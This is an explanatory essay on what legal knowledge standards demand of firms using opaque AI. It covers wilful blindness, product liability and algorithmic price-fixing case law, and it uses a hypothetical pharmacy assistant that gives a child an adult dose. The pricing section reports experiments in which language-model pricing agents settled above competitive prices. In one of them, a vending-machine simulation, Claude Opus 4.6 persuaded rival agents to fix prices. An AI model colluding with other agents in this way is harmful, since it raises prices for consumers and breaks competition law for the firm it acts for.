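# What a legal duty to understand an opaque AI system can reasonably demand

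## Kinds of legal knowledge, and what makes an AI system opaque

A legal duty to understand an AI system holds a firm responsible for what it knew about the system or failed to find out. Few rules go by that name. The duty is mostly part of older law on competition, defective products and banking, where courts and regulators have long asked what a firm knew, should have known or chose not to look into. Those questions developed for cases involving employees whom a judge could question and machines that an engineer could take apart. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time) differs from both because it is an opaque system, meaning that a person cannot trace its outputs to reasons they can follow, even with its code and all its parameters (the numbers set during training).

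Two firms are often involved in such a system. The developer trains the model and either supplies it to others or uses it itself. The deployer uses the system in its own business and may also have built it.

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about medicines. The chain is a deployer, and it pays a developer for access to the underlying model. One evening a father writes a long message about his own prescriptions and asks, near the end, how much fever syrup to give his four-year-old. The assistant gives an adult dose, and the child ends up in hospital. It later emerges that the model tends to do this when a long message mentions an adult's medicines before the child. The chain says nobody could have known this.

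Whether that answer helps the chain depends on what the applicable rule requires someone to prove about the chain's state of mind, and on what anyone could actually have found out.

### From actual knowledge to strict liability

The standards run from actual knowledge, under which an ignorant firm is safe, to strict liability, under which ignorance is no help.

Actual knowledge is what a person or firm in fact knew. *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* (Simons 2022) explains that it requires a belief that is true. A person knows that goods are stolen only if they believe it and the goods are stolen. The claimant or prosecutor must prove that the defendant had this knowledge at the time of the act, so somebody at the chain must have known of the dosing fault before the assistant answered the father. A firm knows things only through people, and courts attribute to it the knowledge of only some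 of them, so what a junior web designer noticed may not count.

On its own, that rule would reward a firm for not looking. The doctrine of wilful blindness prevents this. It applies to someone who suspects that a fact is true and deliberately avoids confirming it, and courts treat that person like one who knew. The leading American statement of the doctrine is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a 2011 US Supreme Court decision about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong appliance maker, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired an attorney to check whether it could legally sell the product, but didn't tell him it was a copy, and he did not find SEB's patent. Pentalpha began selling to an American company in August 1997 and learned of SEB's lawsuit in April 1998. It argued that inducing someone else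 to infringe a patent requires knowledge of the patent, which it did not have until then.

The Court agreed that the offence required knowledge but held that wilful blindness could supply it, on two conditions:

1. The defendant must subjectively believe that there is a high probability that the fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The appeals court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The Supreme Court thought that test too loose, but Pentalpha still lost. According to the official summary that FindLaw prints with the opinion, Pentalpha's decision to copy an overseas model was revealing, and its silence towards the attorney was even more so. Law Journal Newsletters' *The New Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech* (2012) stresses that indifference does not meet the Supreme Court's test, which requires "active efforts"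 to stay ignorant. It also repeats Justice Kennedy's point in dissent that a ruling in a civil patent case appeared to endorse willful blindness for every federal crime that involves knowledge.

In AI, the attorney's counterpart is the outside evaluator. Suppose the chain's pharmacists had reported a run of adult doses given for children, and the managers then commissioned an outside evaluation (a structured test that scores what a model does on chosen inputs) but withheld the reports from the evaluators. A clean result obtained that way would do little to protect the chain, just as the opinion letter did little to protect Pentalpha. But a chain that had never considered dosing errors would not be wilfully blind, however careless it was.

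English courts speak of "blind-eye knowledge". The main authority is *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK. Lord Scott, quoted in a published summary of the case, recalled Nelson at Copenhagen putting the telescope to his blind eye, and required two things: a suspicion that certain facts may exist, and a decision not to take any step to confirm them. The case arose from a fire in the engine room of the *Star Sea* in May 1990, which the crew failed to put out. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that the owners had sent the ship to sea knowing that it was unseaworthy, or had at least turned a blind eye to an incompetent master and defective dampers. The insurers lost because no court had found that the owners suspected either the master's incompetence or the defects in the dampers.

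English judges have interpreted "suspicion" strictly, though it sounds weaker than "high probability". In the *Group Seven* litigation, the suspicion had to be firmly grounded, and a merely negligent failure to investigate was not enough, as Rosling King's *Dispute Resolution Case Law Update* (2019) reports. In a later tax case, CPR Commercials had claimed a zero rate of VAT on exports without holding the evidence of export. The first tribunal upheld penalties for deliberate error, reasoning that the firm could not reasonably have thought its returns accurate. The Upper Tribunal, in *CPR Commercials Limited v The Commissioners for HM Revenue and Customs* (2023), reduced the penalty from deliberate to careless. Simmons & Simmons explain in *Deliberate or careless inaccuracy penalties* (2023) that an unreasonable belief is not the same as blind-eye knowledge.

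The two countries may differ more over what counts as avoidance. A decision to do nothing satisfies Lord Scott's formula, whereas *Global-Tech* refers to deliberate actions. American courts also disagree among themselves. Simons points out that a prominent federal appeals decision, *United States v. Heredia*, did not really require proof of deliberate avoidance. Under an opinion in *United States v. Fofanah*, published by Cetient, a conscious choice to remain ignorant is enough, even without an affirmative step. This disagreement could decide a case involving a firm that drops a proposed test from its budget and does nothing else.

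A firm is reckless if it knows of a serious risk and takes it without justification, even if it did not avoid finding out more. Simons imagines one courier who is almost certain that a package contains drugs and another who puts the chance at twenty percent. The second courier is reckless but does not know that the package contains drugs. The claimant or prosecutor must again prove the state of mind at the time of the act, and must also show that the risk was not worth taking, which can be hard to judge. Simons borrows the example of a drug maker that skips a study of a danger to a few patients because the delay would keep the drug from many others. Even if that decision is wrong, it is not as bad as selling the drug knowing that it will harm those few. The pharmacy chain might make a similar argument about an assistant that answers at three in the morning, when no pharmacist is on duty.

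Rhind (2023), writing about UK tax penalties, draws the line between the two standards differently: someone who turns a blind eye knows what they would find, while a reckless person may have taken no steps to form a view. (The Model Penal Code, a model statute that has shaped much American criminal law, is stricter and requires that the person consciously disregard the risk.)

Under constructive knowledge, the law treats a firm as knowing what a reasonable firm in its place would have found out, whatever it actually knew. In UK tax law, for example, a trader loses the right to deduct VAT on its purchases if it knew or should have known that they were connected with fraud. In *SK Metals Limited & Anor v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal had to consider actual, blind-eye and constructive knowledge together. SK Metals, a new scrap metal wholesaler, had bought from a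 supplier that fraudulently failed to pay its VAT, and the tax authority, HMRC, had refused it more than £600,000 in deductions. HMRC bore the burden of proof, even on what the firm should have known. Both sides accepted that the tribunal might find knowledge for some purchases and not for others, so a firm's constructive knowledge can begin partway through a course of dealing, once there have been enough warning signs.

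Three joined appeals reported as *Moblix Ltd (In Administration) v Revenue & Customs Commissioners* (2010), which Maitland Chambers summarise, show a demanding version of the standard. One trader should have known of the fraud because nothing else reasonably explained the deals it was offered. Another escaped that conclusion because the findings against it were too weak. Negligence is less demanding, since it is enough that the defendant should have known of a substantial and unjustified *risk*. Under the approach in *Moblix*, the chain would ask whether the complaints it had received pointed to a dosing fault and little else. In negligence, it would ask whether a careful pharmacy would have worried about doses at all.

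Due diligence means the inquiries and precautions that a firm must carry out and be able to prove, regardless of what they find. In SK Metals' appeal, it served only as evidence of whether the firm knew or ought to have known of a fraud. HMRC complained that the firm had sent its supplier a customer-check form two months into the relationship, after buying about £1.5 million of metal, and that its checks showed little more than that the supplier existed, had an address and was registered for VAT. The firm still won, because the tribunal found that it neither knew nor ought to have known of the fraud. The late form could itself have breached a free-standing duty of due diligence. Under such a duty, the firm would have had to produce its records, and the relevant dates would have been those on which the checks were due, whether or not anyone was harmed.

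Strict liability does not require knowledge. US patent law combines it with a knowledge rule. A firm that infringes a patent directly is liable whatever it knew, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, while inducing others to infringe requires knowledge. SEB sued Pentalpha on both grounds, but the dispute over what Pentalpha knew, which reached the Supreme Court, concerned only inducement.

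Victims still have things to prove. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, set out the differences for Europe. Under fault-based liability a victim must show that the defendant fell below the proper standard of care and so caused the damage. Under strict liability it is enough that the risk for which the defendant answers came about. Product liability sits close to strict liability, but the victim has to prove a defect, present when the product went on the market, and a causal link to the harm. (In some systems knowledge returns by way of the state-of-the-art defence, for a maker that shows that no one could have discovered the defect with the science of the time.)

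### Why a large neural network is opaque

In conventional software, a programmer writes the instructions. If the chain's assistant were an ordinary program, it would contain a line of code that selects the children's table for patients under twelve, and an engineer looking into the accident could find that line and see what was wrong with it.

Nobody writes such a line in a neural network. The network turns the words of a message into numbers and passes them through many layers, each of which multiplies and adds them using parameters. A large model has billions of parameters, which are close to random before training. The developer shows the network an enormous amount of text, repeatedly measuring how far its predictions are off and having a program adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. This process produces both the model's ability to handle doses and the fault. Neither is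 stored in a separate place in the network, and the same parameters that contribute to the wrong dose also help the model write letters and translate Portuguese.

Opaque AI systems are usually called "black boxes". Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, thinks the metaphor misleads lawyers. Nothing in the computation is hidden in principle. If a self-driving car leaves the road, it does so because a calculation with definite parameters gave that result for that input. Those parameters came from a model, data and a training method that people chose, and the same input gives the same output if all the conditions are the same. Kim thinks calling the system unexplainable makes it too easy to conclude that no human was in control. The European Commission's impact assessment, which Kim criticises, had stated that systems with a billion parameters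 or more may not be understandable in practice.

Kim is right that opacity is a matter of complexity and not of mystery, and right to be suspicious of firms that plead mystery. But a duty to understand needs more than a traceable calculation. A printout of every multiplication behind the father's answer would be complete and accurate, and it would not tell a pharmacist whether the next child will get the wrong dose too. (Interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal computation, try to turn such a record into something a person can use.)

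Past performance is often a safe guide, but not always, which makes opacity matter more. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe how trained systems pick up statistical patterns that need not reflect causes, and may do badly when conditions differ from those of training. Image recognition, for example, can fail under new lighting or against a new background. A long message about two patients may be a similar change in conditions for the pharmacy's system.

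### What a deployer gets when it buys access

Most of this concerns what a person could learn with access to the whole model. The pharmacy chain has much less access. It pays to use the model through an interface, so its software sends text to servers that the developer runs or rents, and receives text back. The developer keeps the parameters, the training data, the record of the model's internal activity and any unpublished test results. The chain can write standing instructions for the assistant, adjust a few settings and log every question and answer. It may also see some visible reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, though developers often supply only a summary.

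Kim's point about identical inputs is of limited use to such a customer. Models often choose each word partly at random, so the chain may resend the father's message and get the correct dose. The developer may also have replaced or retired the version that answered him, so the chain can no longer examine the system that did the harm. A deployer that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, avoids these problems because it can keep the exact version and examine its internals, although these are still opaque.

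### Three situations behind "nobody could have known"

The chain's defence could describe three different situations. The developer may have found the dosing fault in its own tests and not reported it. Nobody may have found it, although anyone could have by sending the assistant a few hundred realistic questions about children. Or no test or inspection available at the time would have revealed it. The term "black box" covers all three, but their legal consequences are very different. The table shows where the chain would stand under each standard, assuming the standard applies to it.

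| Standard | The developer knows, the chain does not | Anyone could find out by testing | No one can yet find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Not liable, though the developer may be | Not liable | Not liable |
| Wilful blindness | Liable if it suspected the fault and avoided asking | Liable if it suspected the fault and avoided testing | Not liable |
| Recklessness | Liable if it knew of a serious risk of wrong doses and ran it without good reason | Liable on the same condition | Liable on the same condition |
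| Constructive knowledge | Liable if a reasonable chain would have asked and got an answer | Liable if a reasonable chain would have run such a test | Not liable |
| Due diligence | In breach if it skipped a required inquiry | In breach if it skipped a required test | In breach if it skipped a required check, even one that would have found nothing |
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable | Liable, unless a state-of-the-art defence applies |

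A plea of ignorance is most likely to be true in the right-hand column, but even there it does not always succeed. Wilful blindness does not apply because, as Simons says, a person who could not have obtained the knowledge has not culpably avoided it. That person may still be reckless. The chain may be unable to discover this particular fault yet know that models of this kind sometimes get doses wrong unpredictably. If that risk is serious and the chain has no good reason to take it with children's medicines, its inability to find the fault is more an argument against launching the assistant than a defence.

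Constructive knowledge, the middle column, helps claimants less than it appears to. After the accident, it is obvious that testing a long message that moved from an adult's prescriptions to a child would have caught the fault, but beforehand that was one of an enormous number of messages the chain might have tried. A court applying this standard therefore has to decide how widely a reasonable pharmacy would have searched, without starting from the father's message.

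Someone also has to show which column a case belongs in, and the best evidence is likely to be the developer's own test records, which neither the family nor the chain holds. Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that an expert would struggle to prove fault or defect even with full access to documentation, training data and logs, and they want the law to lighten the victim's burden. A case can also move from one column to another over time. If a fault that no one could find in March is on a public list of known problems by June, a chain still running the same assistant in July has lost the defence it had in March.

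## What competition law expects a firm to know about its pricing software

The pharmacy chain may also use software to set its prices. If those prices are too high, pleading ignorance may help it more than it did with the child's dose. Charging high prices is generally lawful. Price fixing requires coordination, which means an agreement in the United States and either an agreement or a "concerted practice" in the EU. In a concerted practice, competitors knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competing. A firm may still watch its rivals' prices and respond to them independently. So when two chains buy the same pricing tool and both raise their prices, the dispute is about what each chain knew about the other's conduct and about how the tool used their data.

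### Two European cases about intermediaries

Lithuanian travel agencies sold package tours through an online booking system run by a company called Eturas. In August 2009 Eturas asked a number of them what discount the system should apply, and soon afterwards sent a message announcing a technical change that would cap discounts at 3%. An agency could offer more only by taking extra steps in the system. According to Steptoe's *Cartel liability in the online space requires more than a sent e-mail*, the Lithuanian competition authority fined 30 tour operators and agents more than €1.5 million, relying partly on their failure to object. Lexgo's *Court of Justice clarified the concept of a concerted practice* reports that some agencies responded that they had never read the message.

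The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case, *Eturas* (C-74/14), in 2016. It held that sending a message does not by itself prove that the recipient knew its contents. Other consistent evidence may justify presuming that an agency knew, but the agency must be able to rebut the presumption. Willkie's *The Court Rules on the Burden of Proof* (2016) stresses that courts may not demand "excessive or unrealistic" steps of it. An agency that did know counts as a participant even if it said nothing, unless it publicly distanced itself or reported the matter to the authorities. The agencies couldn't tell who else had received the message, so the Court accepted that a clear objection to Eturas might be enough. K&L Gates point out that an agency could also show that it had systematically given discounts above the cap.

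An agency that never opened its inbox was therefore better off than one that read the message and did nothing. Blind-eye knowledge only partly removes this advantage, because it requires that the agency suspected what the message contained. Vendors of pricing tools also announce changes in emails and release notes that a busy retailer may not read.

*VM Remonts* (C-542/14), also from 2016, concerned outside advisers. Three companies bidding to supply food to Latvian kindergartens shared legal advisers, who coordinated their prices, according to Mondaq's *EU cartel and horizontal developments over the summer*. The advisers used one company's prices as a reference and set the other two offers 5% and 10% lower, according to Eubelius' *An undertaking is not automatically liable for violations of competition law*. The Latvian competition authority fined all three companies, but a regional court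 annulled the decision against the one whose prices were the reference, because nothing showed that it knew about the coordination.

Wathelet (2015), in *Opinion of Advocate General Wathelet*, advised the Court of Justice on the case and favoured presuming the client liable unless it could rebut the presumption. The Court did not go that far. A client does not normally answer for an independent provider's breach of competition law. Global Compliance News (2016) sets out when it does:

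- The provider was in fact working under the client's direction or control.
- The client knew of the anti-competitive aims and meant to contribute to them.
- The client could reasonably have foreseen the anti-competitive acts of its competitors and the provider, and was prepared to accept the risk.

Sanchez-Graells finds the foreseeability condition the least satisfactory part of the judgment. It joins two standards that do not fit together easily. "Could reasonably have foreseen" describes constructive knowledge, but a firm can hardly be "prepared to accept" a risk it never noticed. A court could read the condition as close to recklessness or close to negligence, and that choice would decide the case of a retailer that had never thought about its software vendor.

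### Can a model take the adviser's place?

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that an algorithm set the price. It is responsible for the algorithm as it would be for an employee or outside consultant working under its direction or control. Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025) explains that competitors are likely to be engaging in cartel-like behaviour if they agree to use a common pricing algorithm, which the guidelines call "collusion by code", or knowingly use the same third party's tool as a hub. Van Bael & Bellis' *The new Horizontal Guidelines* (2023) identifies material risks beyond the obvious cases.

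The phrase "direction or control" does not fit a frontier model well. The chain writes the instructions and can switch the model off, but it did not train the model and often cannot predict what it will do. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a commentary on EU law, accepts that a firm answers for a "Predictable Agent" but treats a "Digital Eye" as a harder case, because such a system is so autonomous that its conduct is difficult to attribute to the firm. If a court accepted that distinction, the foreseeability condition in *VM Remonts* would be the natural test to use instead. The firm would then answer for conduct that it could have foreseen from this type of system and was willing to risk.

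The distinction is a bad reason to excuse a firm, though. *VM Remonts* protects clients because an independent adviser is a separate business with its own interests and liability. A model has neither, so if the chain isn't held responsible for it, quite possibly nobody will be. The Commission's approach seems better on this point.

But attribution is not enough, because there must also be some coordination to attribute. If the vendor feeds one chain's confidential prices into another chain's recommendations, *VM Remonts* applies as it stands, since the vendor is an independent provider like the Latvian advisers. If the chain's purchasing agent (an AI system that acts over many steps) emails a rival's agent and the two settle on a price, there has been contact between competitors, and treating the agent like an employee gives a sensible result. The rule cannot reach a model that only reads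 public prices and learns that undercutting is unprofitable. A human manager could lawfully do the same, and attributing the model's conduct to the chain does not create a violation if that conduct was lawful.

No European court has yet had to decide what a firm must know about its pricing software. In 2025, Chambers found almost no precedent. Paul, Weiss' *Enforcement on algorithmic pricing starts to bite in Europe* reports that Commission officials have confirmed several confidential investigations into algorithmic pricing, and that the UK's competition authority considers businesses fully accountable for what they do through algorithms.

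### One vendor and two American rulings

American courts have gone further in two cases about casino hotels that used software from the same vendor, Cendyn. In the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), guests alleged that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had paid for pricing recommendations and that room prices then rose. Each hotel gave the software continuous data on its own prices and occupancy, and the software also took in competitors' public prices. A hotel could put the software on "autopilot", which sent its recommendations straight into the booking system. Cendyn advertised that clients accepted its recommendations 90% of the time.

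The guests lost. They did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data in another's recommendations, and on appeal they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other to follow the software. That left only each hotel's separate licence with Cendyn. The court held that competitors who independently buy the same service do not restrain trade just because prices go up afterwards. The hotels also adopted the software years apart, from late 2004 for Caesars to around 2014 for some others, which did not look much like a joint decision. In April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports.

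In the Third Circuit case *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), guests alleged that Atlantic City casino hotels sent their current, non-public prices and occupancy to Cendyn, whose software processed each hotel's data along with its competitors' and produced recommendations for all of them. For years, casino hotels had sold rooms cheaply to bring in gamblers, and the guests called the new prices a "stark change".

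The lower court had found no "rim", meaning an agreement that links the hotels to one another and not just to Cendyn. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit reversed. It repeated that an agreement needs a "conscious commitment to a common scheme" and that similar prices are not enough without "plus factors", such as a motive to fix prices or conduct against a firm's own interests. But it allowed claimants to rely entirely on circumstantial evidence and found these allegations sufficient. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) identifies the Third Circuit as the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. The guests have not yet proved that any pooling took place.

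Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that claims tend to survive if competitors allegedly contributed non-public, sensitive data that the vendor pooled to make recommendations, and tend to fail otherwise. A claim can also fail later in the case if the software turns out not to pool such data. In *Mach v. Yardi Systems*, a dispute over rent-setting software, a California court gave the defendants summary judgment because the software did not commingle non-public data, according to Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*.

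This makes the American duty to understand narrower than the opacity of the software suggests. Firms in these cases needed to know whose data went into the algorithm, which the vendor could tell them, but they did not need to trace how it arrived at $189 for a Tuesday. A hotel that did not know its rivals' data went in would have a good argument that it never committed itself to a common scheme, but the argument would be much weaker if the vendor's sales brochure had mentioned the pooling.

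### New rules for the data and for the firm's state of mind

RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, has faced the largest set of such claims. In a settlement the US Department of Justice announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed not to use competitors' non-public data when its software generates a recommendation. It may train its models on such data only once the data is at least twelve months old, and the models may not estimate effects for areas smaller than a state. RealPage also agreed to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, and accepted a court-appointed monitor. The settlement includes no admission on any issue of fact or law, according to Patterson Belknap. It binds only RealPage, but other companies that buy pricing software can use its terms to decide what to ask a vendor.

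Multifamily Dive (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the first state ban on rent-setting software with a "coordinating function" in October 2025, and that it took effect that December. Software has this function if it collects data from two or more landlords, analyses them and recommends rents or other terms, whether or not the data are public. A person breaks the law only by acting knowingly or with "reckless disregard". Landlords therefore have a reason to ask vendors whether their software combines data from different landlords. A landlord who knows that such tools often do, and signs up without asking, has taken a risk they could have avoided by emailing the vendor. A small landlord who had never heard of the practice would probably not be reckless.

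On September 29, 2026, a federal judge blocked, for now, the part of the law that forbids landlords to set rents on the recommendations of such software. Devlin explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that the judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech and thought the provision would probably fail the test for restricting it, though she called the matter a "close call". The state has asked her to reconsider, and RealPage has opposed the request, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

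California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, has no comparable wording about knowledge. It prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. The definition covers any method used by two or more persons that draws on competitor data to influence prices, and it does not exempt public data. The Las Vegas software, as the guests described it, would probably meet this definition. Claimants still have to show a conspiracy or coercion, but their complaints no longer have to allege facts tending to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently.

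### High prices without instructions

None of these rules clearly covers software that arrives at high prices by itself. That possibility was mostly speculation for years, until Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that quite simple programs could do this. They put two Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which action works best in each situation, into a simulated market. In each round, both programs chose from 15 prices and could see only the previous round's prices. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

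The economists measured the result as the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the programs captured:

gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The programs' profit gain was typically 0.7 to 0.9, on a scale where zero is full competition and one is full monopoly. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both climbed back over the next few rounds. Because a cut predictably led to a costly response, the high prices were not just a failure to find the competitive price. The gain fell with more sellers but stayed above 0.5 with four.

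The usual objection was that learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, far more than a shop would tolerate. Language models weaken this objection a good deal. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices in a similar two-seller market lasting 300 rounds. Each round, the model received recent prices, sales and profits, along with its own earlier plans and notes. They told it to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices still settled above the competitive level.

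The researchers then tested two versions of the instructions. The version with a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales led to lower prices, though they were still above the competitive level. With the other version, the model's notes referred more to the risk of setting off a price war. So an innocent sentence in a retailer's instructions can change the market price, and the retailer will not find this out unless it tries another wording.

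In newer experiments, models do more than set prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha, Cai and colleagues, 2024), models competed in several products at once and tended to divide the products between them, which a check on prices alone could miss. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran a simulation in 2026 in which models managed competing vending machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, persuaded its three competitors to join it in charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. A competition lawyer would readily recognise this as an agreement, unlike the behaviour of the 2020 programs, which did not communicate. A deployer that lets its agent write to competitors can no longer easily claim that such an agreement was unforeseeable.

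These were all simulations. The best field evidence concerns German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used sudden changes in pricing behaviour to infer which stations had adopted algorithms. Margins did not rise at stations without a nearby competitor. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted. That pattern fits weaker competition better than more skilful pricing, though the researchers could not observe the software itself.

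### What a retailer's own sales can reveal

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit for collusion that uses only the seller's own records, so a retailer could run it without seeing its rivals' data or the inside of the algorithm. The audit measures regret, the extra profit that the seller would have made by charging a different price. A seller that competes has little regret in the long run, because it takes profitable price cuts when they are available. A seller that forgoes those cuts because its rivals would respond has more regret.

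Suppose the chain pays £4 for a bottle of vitamins. Its software charges £8 on nine days in ten and £7 on the tenth, choosing at random. The audit would go as follows:

1. Record the probability of each price every day, the price actually charged and the number of bottles sold.
2. Estimate sales at each price. Over 100 days, about ten days at £7 bring in 1,600 sales. Each of those days had a one-in-ten chance of getting that price, so divide by 0.1. The estimate is 16,000 bottles had the price been £7 throughout, or 160 a day. The same calculation gives 100 a day at £8.
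3. Work out the profit, which is (price − cost) × sales. At £8 it is £400 a day, and at £7 it is £480.
4. For each price charged, find the replacement that would have earned most on the same days with rivals' prices unchanged. Here a day at £8 has a regret of £80.
5. Average the regret over all the days and check whether it shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

The fourth step treats each price separately, and economists call the result calibrated regret. A simpler test would compare the seller's whole record with the best single price. But Hartline, Wang and Zhang show in a 2025 sequel that if a program passes only this test, a rival can manipulate it into charging too much.

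The random variation is essential because, if the software had charged £8 every day, the chain would not know how much it could have sold at £7. The sequel relaxes the requirement for data on every possible price by assuming the worst regret consistent with the records, but a seller that never experiments still has little evidence to offer.

A firm could exploit an outside audit by overstating its costs. If the chain claimed that a bottle cost it £5.50, profit would come to £250 at £8 and £240 at £7, and the regret would vanish. The regulator would have to decide which costs are believable. The chain knows what it pays, so its own audit can be more reliable than the regulator's.

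Even so, £80 a day justifies an investigation but doesn't prove collusion. The software may set prices badly. Customers may also have bought two bottles on the cheap days and none the following week, which would make £7 look better than it was. A seller could also pass the audit in a market that was barely competitive. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if one seller uses a low-regret algorithm and its competitor then optimises against it, prices can approach the monopoly level without either seller threatening to retaliate. Low regret also wouldn't excuse a chain that had knowingly joined a pooling arrangement, because under American law an agreement to fix prices is illegal even without proof of its effects.

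### Checks before and after adopting a tool

Before signing, the chain should ask the vendor in writing whether the tool uses other customers' non-public data, either in training or when it makes recommendations, and how old those data are. It should also ask where its own data go. The contract should include the answers and require the vendor to report any changes. The chain should also check what the sales material promises. Better forecasts are a harmless promise, but if the material says the whole market will stop discounting, it is evidence of what the buyer was told. The chain should record its reasons for buying the tool and keep the power to override its recommendations.

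If the tool contains a language model, the chain can run it against copies of itself in a simulated market. Because the chain sets the demand and costs in the simulation, it can calculate the competitive price and measure how far above it the model's prices settle. It should test several versions of the instructions, including one in which a competitor's agent proposes that they stop undercutting each other, and use statistics to decide how many runs are enough. The chain should also prevent the agent from contacting competitors if it has no need to.

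Once the tool is running, someone at the chain has to read the vendor's messages. If one announces a cap on discounts or a new feature that aligns prices with competitors', the chain should follow *Eturas* by objecting clearly in writing, continuing to give larger discounts where they make commercial sense, and considering whether to report the matter. It should also keep some random price variation, log the probabilities and repeat the regret calculation regularly, for example every quarter. Where the law allows, it can hold prices down in a few randomly chosen branches and watch how competitors respond.

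Several signs suggest that a firm has missed something about its pricing software. Margins rise after a competitor adopts the same tool, though costs and demand have not changed. The regret figures repeatedly show profitable price cuts that the software didn't make, or a rival quickly matches each cut before both prices drift back up. Managers who used to override one recommendation in five now override almost none. Any of these can have an innocent explanation, but a firm that has seen two or three of them and still hasn't asked whose data the vendor uses is close to turning a blind eye.

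## What product liability and negligence expect a firm to know about harm

Much of the law on what a firm should know about its products' harms grew out of American cases about asbestos and medicines, in which manufacturers argued that nobody had known of the danger when they sold the product.

Clarence Borel installed insulation in Texas for more than thirty years, and the asbestos in it killed him. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the makers of the insulation. The court held a manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert in its field. A manufacturer must keep up with scientific findings, and the court presumes that it knows them. It must also test its product in proportion to the danger. There was evidence that none of the makers had tested how their insulation affected the people who installed it, so they could not use their lack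 of test results as an excuse.

This standard is a more demanding form of constructive knowledge. A reasonable pharmacy might never read research on how language models fail, but an expert maker of an assistant that answers questions about medicines would.

The New Jersey Supreme Court went further in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), another asbestos case. It rejected the defence that the danger had been unknowable, because strict liability concerns the product and not the maker's conduct. The court also doubted that juries could work out what science might have discovered decades earlier, since that depended partly on how much the industry chose to spend on research. AI developers likewise decide much of what anyone studies about their models.

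Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the court limited *Beshada* to the facts of that case. *Feldman* concerned an antibiotic that had discoloured a small child's teeth. The court judged the maker by what it knew or could reasonably have known when it distributed the drug, but required the maker to prove that the information had not been available. A maker that learned of the danger later had to warn people as soon as it reasonably could.

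### The European directive

The EU's position is close to *Feldman*. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, unless they can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left a one-day gap between the two directives until a correction in May 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a later substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. A chain that launched its assistant in October and switches to a new model in February should assume that the new rules apply.

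Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that this applies whether the software runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use, the intended users' needs and the effect of any ability to keep learning after launch. The list does not include the maker's knowledge of the defect. In the case of the four-year-old, a court would probably find that parents may expect a pharmacy's assistant to give a child's dose for a child, and that the chain should have foreseen long messages about a whole family's medicines.

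Makers of ordinary goods can often escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence for defects due to software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, which a developer has for as long as it runs the model on its own servers.

### When a deployer becomes a manufacturer

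The chain did not train the model, but it may still count as a manufacturer. Article 4 includes any firm that presents itself as the maker by putting its name or trademark on a product, which the chain does if the assistant carries its brand. The chain has probably also developed a product by combining the model with instructions and a web page. The model is then a component. If it made the assistant defective, its developer is liable alongside the chain, and the family can claim the full amount from either.

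If the chain only offers a vendor's assistant under the vendor's name, it more likely counts as a distributor. As a distributor, it becomes liable if nobody can identify a responsible firm in the EU and the chain fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

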